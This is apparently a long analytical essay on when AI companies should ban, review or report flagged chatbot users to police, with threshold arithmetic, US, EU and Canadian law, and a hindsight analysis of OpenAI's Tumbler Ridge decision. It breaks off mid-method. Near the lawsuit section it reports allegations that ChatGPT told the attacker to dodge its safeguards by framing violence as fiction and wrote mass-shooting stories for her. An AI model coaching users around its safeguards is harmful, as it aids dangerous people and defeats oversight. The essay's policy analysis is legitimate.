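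For the other systems, there is a strong argument that a quick check is a negligible burden compared with a death. About 800 of the Lawrence alerts were non-issues. If each took a member of staff 15 minutes (an invented figure), the district spent about 200 hours on them over ten months, while around 400 other alerts deserved attention. Many parents would accept that. Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored to "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors", according to Fortune (2025), which reports that Gaggle monitors about six million American students. A school board member in Lawrence said more cautiously that sometimes "you have to look at the trade for the greater good".

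The argument works as long as the check is quick and the person doing it is free to conclude that nothing is wrong. Reading the rest of a flagged chat meets both conditions, and the user may never know it happened. Prevent's first assessment comes fairly close, since specialist officers do it and most people leave the process soon afterwards. Even there, among the people whom panels took on and whose answer was recorded, 45% did not consent to support. The arrest in Tennessee was not a check of this kind.

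An AI company has little control over what the police do with its referral. The South Korean user got a visit from the police, while the Brazilian farmer, who denies the accusations, spent weeks in custody. A company that assumes every referral leads to a short conversation with a trained officer will underestimate the harm its mistakes cause, especially in countries where it has never asked how the police handle referrals.

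## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

Before a company acts on a flagged chat, it has to weigh the harm it might prevent against the harm it might do to someone innocent. It can turn this into a rule with three quantities:

- p is the probability that the user is planning harm
- B is the expected harm that the step prevents if the user is planning it
- C is the cost of the step to a harmless person.

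If the company acts, it has a chance p of preventing B and a chance 1 − p of causing C. Acting does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the company should act when p is above this threshold:

p = C / (B + C)

The bank used the same formula when it weighed the cost of a report against the fine for missing a launderer, but it counted only its own costs. An AI company that ignored harm to its users would set C close to zero and refer almost anyone to the police.

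### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose an attack would do 100,000 points of harm, on a scale where 1 point is the harm a closer review does to a harmless user's privacy. B is then 100,000 multiplied by the chance that the step would prevent the attack. These values are invented.

| Step | Chance of preventing the attack | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | 20% | 20,000 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
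| Ban | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 21 |
| Police referral | 50% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 11 |

In the earlier example with a billion users, a flagged user had a 1 in 11,000 chance of planning harm. That is high enough for a closer review but far too low for a ban or a referral. If the company set a single threshold of 1 in 20,000 for every response, it would report about a million harmless people to the police. Raising that threshold to 1 in 11 would prevent those reports, but then nobody would review the flagged chats either.

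A ban harms a harmless user a hundredth as much as a referral does, but the probability that he is planning harm must still be about half as high to justify it. The threshold is this high because a ban prevents little, since it leaves a dangerous man with his gun and his grievance.

A referral also does little good if the police can't act on it. San Francisco officers had the name of the user who threatened Anthropic but not his messages. If missing information like that cut the chance of preventing an attack from 50% to 5%, B would fall to 5,000. A harmless person would still get the visit, so the threshold would rise to 1 in 2. The company can also lower the threshold by making its referrals more useful. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, which should help a warning reach the right officers sooner.

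The formula only compares a step with doing nothing. If a user has a 1 in 10 chance of planning harm, that is above the threshold for referral, which has an average gain of 0.1 × 50,000 − 0.9 × 5,000, or 500 points. But closer review gains almost 2,000 points, so the company should review the case further before it calls anyone. Referral becomes the better choice when the chance of planned harm reaches about 1 in 7. If the attack might come tonight, though, a review that takes until tomorrow might have, say, only a 2% chance of preventing it. Referral is then better than review almost as soon as the chance of planned harm passes the referral threshold of 1 in 11.

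The rule fails for very large harms if the company applies it mechanically, because the value of each referral depends on how many others the company sends. If a biological attack counts as 100 billion points and a referral has the same 50% chance of preventing it, the threshold for a referral is 1 in 10 million. That was the base rate in the earlier example, so the company would have to report all one billion users. The police could not act on a billion reports, so the chance that any one of them would work would fall sharply, and B would fall with it.

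The formula also cannot settle borderline cases. The same evidence put a user's chance of planning harm at 1 in 90 or at better than 1 in 2, depending on how many users were planning harm, and the threshold of 1 in 11 lies between those estimates. But using the formula can make a company write down how much harm to innocent people it will accept, and for what.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

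The evidence in this table is a suggestion, not any company's rule.

| Step | Evidence needed | Can the company undo it? | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | One credible flag | Mostly, but someone has read private messages | The case sits in a queue while the user acts |
| Changed reply | Warning signs in recent chats | Yes, in the next reply | A harmless user gets poor answers, and a planner looks elsewhere |
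| Ending the chat | Repeated fixation on hurting someone | Yes, the user can start another | It interrupts someone who was calming down |
| Ban | A clear and serious breach of the rules | Yes, on appeal | The company can no longer see what the user writes |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of serious danger, and a contact who is safe to tell | No | The contact may be the target, or may punish the user |
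| Police referral | A credible plan, usually from several signs that fit together | No | Officers may arrest or hurt a harmless person |

OpenAI's October post described two changes to ChatGPT's replies. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny. It will also refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, whatever their reason, even if the details are available elsewhere. Refusing everyone requires no evidence about the user, so it can't single out an innocent person, but it makes the chatbot less useful to historians, and a determined planner can still search the web. An advantage of responding to warning signs in this way is that the company can stop helping a user and still see what they ask next.

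The company loses that if it bans the user. He may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or move to a rival chatbot or a model that runs on his own computer. He also learns that his activity was noticed. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a hosting service that suspends an account to give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons", including the facts it relied on. This protects a novelist who wants to appeal, but it could also show someone planning an attack which messages led to the ban.

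If a company intends to refer someone to the police, it should therefore consider whether to ban the account before or after the referral. Anthropic took nearly four days to report its San Francisco user, and a ban at the start of such a delay would warn a user long before the police came. Keeping the account open with restricted replies would avoid this, but the company would then be knowingly serving a person it thinks may kill someone, which few companies would want to explain afterwards.

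A parent who is notified may know whether there is a gun in the house. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't see the conversations, but in rare cases of possible acute distress, OpenAI may alert them after a human review, sharing only the information they need to keep the child safe. Since July 2026, they have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the account over violence, Constantin reports. For adults, OpenAI announced a feature in April that lets a user choose a trusted contact in advance. OpenAI described it as a way to get the user more support and did not mention threats to other people. The contact could be the intended victim, since a man who is planning to kill his wife may well have chosen her.

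A company that counts on notifying parents as a milder alternative to calling the police needs to know how often those notices arrive. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, simulated children in crisis using ChatGPT and found that the promised parental notices almost never arrived. The tests covered self-harm, not violence against others, and the group's research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI.

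### How OpenAI's wording changed

In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Its test was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (Daily Sabah), which the company described as a very high bar (The Express Tribune, 2026). In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary described the same decision in terms of "planning", which is narrower than risk, since a man who buys a gun in a rage may be a serious risk to his family without having planned anything.

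According to the letter, OpenAI had already relaxed the test "several months ago". The new criteria could be met even if a user never mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. The April 2026 post repeated this publicly. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. The change therefore seems to have made a practical difference, although the company already knew what the user had done when O'Leary wrote this.

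Both versions kept the word "imminent". The April post first describes an "imminent and credible risk", then says there may still be "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" when a user leaves out the details. These are different tests, because the first means that violence is probably close, while the second could describe almost any furious person with a rifle. An outsider can't tell which test a reviewer applies, and two reviewers might apply different ones.

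OpenAI has a separate test for when the police ask it for data. Under its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) normally requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of a user's chats. It makes an exception if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury, and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. This exception closely follows American law.

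### What "imminent" leaves out

Suppose a user writes in March that he has bought a gun and will open fire at his old school's reunion in June. He has given a target, a means and a date, which is more than most threats contain. But the attack is three months away, so the risk is not imminent on a strict reading of the word.

Cases like this may not be rare. In the FBI's study, most attackers whose planning time was known had planned for at least a week. If a company's test can be met only in the final days before an attack, the company loses most of the time in which somebody could have stepped in.

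Waiting can be reasonable, because many people drop such plans, the police may be unable to do much about a threat to act in June, and the user's later messages may show that he was writing a story. But waiting helps only if the company can still read those messages. The worst combination is to decide that the danger is not imminent and then ban the user, because the company can then no longer see whether it becomes imminent.

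Imminence is a good reason to skip further review, as the calculation about an attack tonight showed, but it is a poor sign of whether someone has a plan. A company could stop requiring it for referral and use it to decide how fast to act. The company could call within the hour about an attack planned for tonight, and investigate fully before sending a written report about one planned for June.

### What American law permits

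The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from giving the contents to the government. One exception, section 2702(b)(8) of title 18, lets a provider disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the authorities need the information immediately. Van Dort (2026) points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that no American law requires a provider to report a credible threat of violence.

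The exception fits the reunion case badly, because a company would find it hard to argue in March that an attack in June requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's insistence on imminence may therefore partly be legal caution. The Act has other exceptions, including one for users' consent, which a company might try to obtain through its terms of service. How far the Act covers chatbots is also debatable, since Congress had in mind services that carry messages between people, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company itself.

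Therapists in many American states have a duty to warn or protect people their patients threaten, which stems from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. About two months later he killed her. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that requires breaking the patient's confidentiality.

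California later narrowed the duty by statute. A therapist can now be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. OpenAI's test requires imminence, which the statute does not mention, but does not require a named target. The reunion threat might well meet the Californian test in March. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

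The duty rests on the relationship between a therapist and a patient, so it does not automatically extend to a company whose chatbot people confide in. A reviewer at the company also has only a text and a few minutes to judge it, whereas a therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant. If courts held AI companies to a similar duty, the companies would have the same reason as banks to report too much.

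But the case shows a gap in the six responses, since none of them warns the person in danger. The psychologist reported the man to the police, as an AI company does in a referral, but this failed because the police misjudged him. If Tarasoff had been warned, she could have stayed with relatives. An AI company, though, often can't find the intended victim, and a mistaken warning would frighten the person who received it and could ruin the user's life. The American emergency exception also covers disclosure to government bodies but not to victims, so in most cases the company would have to rely on the police to pass the warning on.

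### What European law requires

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act goes further than American law. A hosting service that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime may have happened already, be happening now or be likely to happen, so it need not be imminent. If the service can't tell which member state is concerned, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the police in the country where it is established, which is Ireland for OpenAI's European users.

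This rule covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. It applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information supplied by users at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it keeps people's prompts and the custom versions of the chatbot that they build. They also acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on how to classify search engines legally, and ChatGPT is partly a search engine.

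The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), but the decision did not resolve this question. The classification brings risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027, but it is based on the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. The chat function is the most relevant part of the service because people confide in it, yet its status is the least certain. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about stored prompts seems strong for saved conversations, and a cautious company would assume that Article 18 applies.

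The company would then have to work out when the duty begins. If it "becomes aware" as soon as its software flags a chat, the detector in the earlier example would produce a million reports about harmless people. If it becomes aware when a trained reviewer finds grounds for suspicion, the number might be in the hundreds. In its consultation response, *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026), the software industry group BSA asked the Commission to clarify both "becoming aware" and "suspicion". It also complained that companies would need to know the criminal law of 27 countries, and warned of over-reporting. BSA's members have an obvious interest in a narrow duty, but the ambiguity is real. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) records that the Commission itself sought views on which parts of the process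 needed clarification.

According to its introductory notes, the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. A company must report a threat it comes across, but it would need other legal authority to score every European user's history for signs of violence. Article 17 entitles users to reasons for a ban but doesn't mention police referrals, so a user could get a full explanation of his ban without learning why the company referred him to the police.

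### What Canada has proposed

Van Dort notes that Canadian privacy law already allows, but does not require, companies to disclose personal information in an emergency. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes a bill, introduced on 10 June 2026, that would require chatbot services to take "emergency measures in crisis situations". The summaries of the bill do not describe a duty to call the police. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they alert them. These disclosures would give the public some of the figures missing from OpenAI's total of 200 referrals.

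Commentators read one part of the bill differently. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, from another law firm, BD&P, says a chatbot would have to direct users who express an intent to harm to suitable crisis services, which could mean showing them a helpline number. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, describes companies referring the conversations themselves to such services, which might include the police. The difference matters a great deal to the user, because showing a helpline number only changes the chatbot's reply and does almost no harm to a person who poses no threat, while forwarding the chat could amount to a police referral.

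### The argument over a lower bar

Daily Sabah quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, as wanting companies to "escalate further" whenever they have a chance to alert the police. Van Dort proposes a law requiring companies to send a national tipline content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. Independent experts would then decide what to pass to the police. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies, which have their own reputations to protect. But if the tipline received everything the software flagged, the experts would have to sort through the same million harmless users. The plan makes more sense if companies send only the cases their own reviewers can't resolve.

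The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, opposes simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations. It cites privacy and Canada's constitutional rights, and wants regulators to focus on chatbot design. Better design could prevent some harm earlier, but a reviewer would still have to decide what to do about the man with the reunion. Epoch Times adds that the bill's vague terms and heavy penalties would push companies to send false positives to the police. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for the most serious offences. The worry about false positives is plausible given how banks behave, but less so if the bill penalises companies for hiding their procedures rather than for failing to refer someone.

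The article also objects that company referrals could give the police private messages that they would normally need a judge's permission to read. Everyone who uses a chatbot then loses some protection, even if nobody ever reports them, so C is too small if it includes only the harm to the harmless person who gets a visit.

A lower bar can mean reporting plans that are further off, or reporting people who are less likely to have a plan. The case for reporting distant plans is strong. If an attack is three months away, the company could send a short report and the police could ask a judge for the full conversation, whereas there is no time for a warrant when an attack may be hours away. OpenAI's American arm will preserve a user's data for 90 days if the police make a valid request, and for another 90 if they ask again. Even a short report reveals something the user wrote in private. The emergency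 exception may not cover reports of distant plans, so American companies might need a change in the law to send them.

Referring users who are less likely to be planning harm is harder to defend. With the invented values, if the company also refers users who have a 1 in 100 chance of planning harm, it refers 99 harmless people for each additional planner. Those 99 people suffer 495,000 points of harm in total, and the referrals prevent 50,000 points.

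The threshold is lower if a referral does less damage. If a trained officer telephoned first, and this did 500 points of damage to a harmless person but worked just as often, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 100. A company can't order a police force to telephone first, but it can ask how the force handles such reports before sending any, and require stronger evidence where the usual response is an armed visit.

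## Judging a missed warning after the event

Unless a company reports everyone it flags, it will eventually fail to report a user who goes on to kill. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account, and nearly everyone who has since judged that decision knew that eight people had died. A fair judgement uses only what OpenAI could see in June 2025.

### The case in order

Police had dealt with the attacker for years before the shooting. Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officers repeatedly visited her home over concerns about her mental health, and they apprehended her more than once for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. They also seized guns from the house a couple of years before the attack, but returned them after a successful court petition. Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in the province, described this history only after the shooting, according to Q107's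 *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI presumably knew none of it. McDonald gave few dates, so it isn't clear how much of this happened before June 2025, or whether the guns were back in the house by then.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged her account. Staff considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company then banned the account but did not tell the police. What else happened inside OpenAI that month is less certain.

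| Claim about June 2025 | How well supported it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI considered telling the police | Established, because the company said so itself |
| The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| About a dozen employees reviewed the chats, and some wanted to call the police | The Journal reported it from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP | Plaintiffs allege it in court |
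| Public relations officials overruled the investigators | Plaintiffs allege it in court, and OpenAI denies it |

Israel National News and Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* both relay the Journal's report. Edelson, the law firm suing OpenAI for the victims, has a reason to stress how alarmed the staff were. But some kind of debate probably took place, since OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

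The claim about public relations officials is much weaker. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't vouch for firsthand, and points to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a statement by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The quoted parts don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more for judging the decision than who overruled them.

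After the ban, the user opened a second account that OpenAI did not notice. The company loosened its referral criteria in the following months.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and O'Leary wrote that the company then gave it to the police.

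British Columbia officials complain that OpenAI met them on 11 February without mentioning the flagged account and did not ask for an RCMP contact until the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. OpenAI may have been hiding the account, or it may not yet have matched the attacker's name to it. The ban was public by 21 February. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the June account under its newer criteria.

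In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The apology doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it, because people also regret reasonable decisions that end terribly.

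### What the lawsuits have added

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that day that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province therefore seems to have made this argument before it could read the whole record.

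Three days later, Sharma responded to a Mother Jones article on the chats. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article did not describe its sources. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that is true, a reviewer should have given little weight to any later claim by the attacker that she was writing stories.

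In December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats quoted in the lawsuits secret, apart from narrow redactions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the complete logs were not yet public because the two sides still had to negotiate sealing them. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That ruling was about secrecy in court, but if other judges agree, American companies would have less reason to require an emergency before reporting a user.

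An amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT wrote a series of stories for the attacker in which she shot a child and carried out a mass shooting in a mall. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) dates these stories to "the months before" the attack. The exact months matter for judging the June decision, because OpenAI's reviewers could not have read any story she requested after it.

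In its 7 December motion to dismiss the suits, OpenAI defended ChatGPT by counting more than 1,800 refusals and over 500 replies that suggested the user get professional help. But that many refusals are also a sign of a fixation. Bot Mutiny's account of the motion doesn't say when the refusals happened. If many came before the ban, the June reviewers had more to worry about than a few days of violent scenes, and if most came afterwards, OpenAI's software had many chances to flag the second account.

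OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, because it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The court had not ruled on this by 8 December. Even if OpenAI wins, its decision could have been a bad one, since the law often allows bad decisions.

Official inquiries may cover more than the lawsuits do. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the killer got her guns, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026). JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* adds that the inquest will examine AI's role. Bronskill's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (2026) reports that the RCMP was still withholding details of the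 guns in September because its investigation was active.

### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how hard it is to set aside a known outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he gave people a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened. Everyone then used the description to estimate how likely each ending had been.

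| Ending | Average estimate by people told nothing | Average estimate by people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |

The British won, so the effect appeared even when Fischhoff had told people a false ending. In further experiments, he asked people who had been told an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that ending a higher probability than people who hadn't been told it. The ending people believed also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

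This last result is a particular problem for anyone rereading a chat account. Someone who knows about the shooting will treat the gun scenes as the most important part of the account and pass over whatever else the user talked about. Reviewers in June 2025 had to decide how much the gun scenes mattered without knowing that a shooting would follow.

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the people judging it know what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but that kills 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the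 operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died.

The doctor had the same information in both versions, and the students knew the risk was 8%. Baron and Hershey found the same effect in five studies, which also covered gambles for money. The students they asked said outcomes should not count in such judgements, but counted them anyway.

A jury would face both problems. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a similar judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They gave others the same information, told them that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. In this group, 57% said yes. Warning participants about hindsight made almost no difference.

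None of this shows that OpenAI was right in June 2025. People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, but it may still have been likely enough to act on.

### Pearl Harbor, and when hindsight becomes an excuse

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, made the classic case for excusing a missed warning. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked why the United States had not expected Japan's attack on the American base in Hawaii in December 1941, although American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but at the time the useful signals had arrived among many irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise. Some reports pointed to an attack on South-East Asia, others to a war with the Soviet Union or to sabotage.

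In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. This now looks like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and some American officers thought it just wanted shorter reports.

The main objection is that some of the warnings were strong at the time. Tokyo had not asked for other harbours to be divided up in this way, and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, later complained that nobody had sent him the message. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft, and an officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers. Good signals can stand out before an event. Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and the American fleet was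 waiting there.

If officials could always reply that the signs became clear only later, nobody could ever hold them responsible for missing a warning. Documents written before the event help separate real mistakes from those that appear only in hindsight, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen. If OpenAI's files from June 2025 contain an investigator's note calling the user a credible threat, as the plaintiffs allege, hindsight did not bias that note. A court would still need to know how often the same investigator wrote the same thing about users who never hurt anyone.

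Wohlstetter's argument fits the user's second account better than the first. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so one returning user could easily go unnoticed. But OpenAI's software had already flagged the first account, and if the Journal is right, about a dozen people were discussing it. It was lost in noise only if the staff were having many similar debates about other users.

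After the September 2001 attacks, people made the opposite error and mistook ordinary bets on airline stocks for clear signals. Researchers could compare those bets with years of ordinary trading, but outsiders can't make that kind of comparison for the Tumbler Ridge account.

### The number that outsiders don't have

The fair question is what share of accounts with similar content belonged to people who went on to commit violence:

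share = similar accounts whose users later attacked someone ÷ all similar accounts

The public knows of one account that counts toward this fraction's numerator and has no figure for its denominator. The table uses invented totals to show how much the fraction depends on the denominator.

| Similar accounts reviewed in a year | Users who later attacked someone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
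| 500 | 1 | 1 in 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

With the invented costs used earlier, a company should refer a user to the police when the chance of planned harm is above 1 in 11. Not referring the user would be a clear mistake in the first row and a defensible decision in the other two. In the last row, a company that rightly decided 10,000 times not to refer a user would still have failed to refer one killer.

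Even a correct count would exaggerate the risk if people chose the year because an attack happened in it. If such an attack followed only once in ten years, the average share over those ten years would be a tenth of the figure in the table. The share could also be too low, because a company may never learn that a user it cleared later attacked someone, especially if the police had no reason to look at the chats.

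Someone also has to define "similar" without using the outcome. It could mean any account with violent scenes, only accounts where the scenes went on for several days, or only accounts that reviewers disagreed about. The last definition is probably the fairest, because it compares the account with the cases staff found hardest. If someone keeps adding details from the attacker's life to the definition, only the attacker's account will fit it, and the share of "similar" accounts whose users carried out an attack will be 100%.

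### The case for a referral

The argument for calling the police is that OpenAI and the police each had part of the evidence. OpenAI could see violent scenes that reportedly continued for several days, which makes a passing mood less likely. The police knew about the visits to the home, the apprehensions and the seized guns. OpenAI didn't know that this user had such a record, but it knew that police often have information a chat company lacks.

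Canadian law would also have let the police act on a report without waiting for a crime. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, officers can seize a person's guns, sometimes without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think that the person is a danger to themselves or others. A judge reviews the evidence and can ban the person from having guns for up to five years. Since 2023, anyone has also been able to ask a court for an emergency order that removes a person's guns for up to 30 days. If the dangerous person lives with a gun owner, a court can make the owner store the guns elsewhere. Q107, which describes these powers, quotes a defence lawyer who says people very rarely get their guns back. This family did, but if OpenAI had reported the chats in time, the report might have given a judge a reason to refuse the petition for the guns' return.

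Doctors can also hold a patient under British Columbia's Mental Health Act for as long as they keep renewing the certificates that justify it, according to CKOM. Knowing what the user had been writing might have affected how they assessed her.

The ban, by contrast, was unlikely to prevent much, and the staff could have foreseen that in June.

### The case against a referral

The attack came eight months after the ban and doesn't prove that the user already had a plan in June. Most published descriptions of the June chats mention violent scenarios, which many people write without meaning any harm. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. The plaintiffs quote the company's label for the flag, "gun violence activity and planning", but that may just be the name of a broad category that covers fiction as well as real plots.

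The reported debate among the staff also supports this side, because if a dozen people read the chats and disagreed, the evidence was probably not overwhelming. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the company's failure to call the police did not surprise him. But he worked there in 2024, so he did not take part in the June decision and probably never saw the file.

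A call to the police also might not have prevented the attack. They already knew the attacker well, and several interventions had not stopped her. McDonald said officers had never seized the shotgun believed to have been used at the home or the main gun used at the school, and in February he did not know where the school gun had come from. Officers visiting in June 2025 might not have found either gun.

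If so, the threshold for a referral should have been higher. Suppose, with the same invented point values as before, that a referral eight months ahead had a 10% chance of preventing the attack instead of 50%. The expected benefit would fall from 50,000 points to 10,000, and the threshold would rise from 1 in 11 to 1 in 3. The province's claim that one call "could" have prevented the attack is true even if the chance was small.

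The case for a referral is a little stronger than the case against one, based on the public evidence. The police were much better placed than OpenAI to find out whether the user was dangerous, and they had legal ways to act. But this judgment depends on unnamed sources being right that the messages spanned several days and that staff were divided. If hundreds of accounts a year caused the same debate and nearly all their owners were harmless, the decision not to refer this one would be reasonable.

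OpenAI can also be criticized, without hindsight, for banning a user it judged not to be an imminent danger. Anyone could have pointed out in June 2025 that the company would no longer be able to see what she was doing.

### What OpenAI's newer rules can and cannot prove

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account suggests that the new rules would catch at least one account that the old ones missed. It doesn't show how likely the user was to be planning violence in June 2025.

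The statement is limited even as evidence about the rules. Whoever checked the account against them knew about the attack, and Fischhoff's participants could not ignore what they knew even when he asked them to. The evidence would also be stronger if OpenAI had said how many other accounts from June 2025 the new rules would refer. If they would refer only three, they are probably much better at picking out dangerous users, but if they would refer 3,000, OpenAI may only have lowered its threshold for referral.

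OpenAI wrote in its letter to the government that it had adopted the more flexible criteria months earlier, apparently before the attack. It could then have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned for violence but not referred to the police. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check in the letter. If the June account does meet the new criteria, reviewing the old cases that winter might have led OpenAI to refer it to the police before anyone died.

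### How to review the decision without knowing the outcome

The best way to judge the June decision is to give the file to people who don't know that it belonged to a killer.

First, someone outside the review prepares a file of every message and account detail that OpenAI's staff could see when they made the decision in June 2025, including the ordinary ones. The file should leave out the second account, later chats, the attacker's police record and all news of the shooting. It should also leave out the staff's recommendations, because new reviewers might simply follow them. An auditor can compare those recommendations with the new reviewers' conclusions at the end.

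That person then mixes the file with perhaps 99 others that software flagged for the same reason at about the same time, and whose users have harmed nobody as far as anyone can tell. The other files should be as hard to judge as the attacker's. If they are all obvious thrillers, the attacker's file will stand out just because it isn't one. It would be better to draw the files at random from the cases that staff passed to a closer review than to have them chosen by someone who knows which file is the attacker's. The reviewers should not know how many of the files ended in violence.

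Each reviewer works alone and answers two questions about every file. The first is whether the rules of June 2025 called for a referral, which tests how well the staff applied the rules. The second is whether the reviewer would have called the police if the choice had been theirs, which tests the rules themselves. Reviewers should write down their reasons before they see anyone else's answers.

The results mean little until the attacker's file is compared with the harmless ones. Suppose ten reviewers answer the second question.

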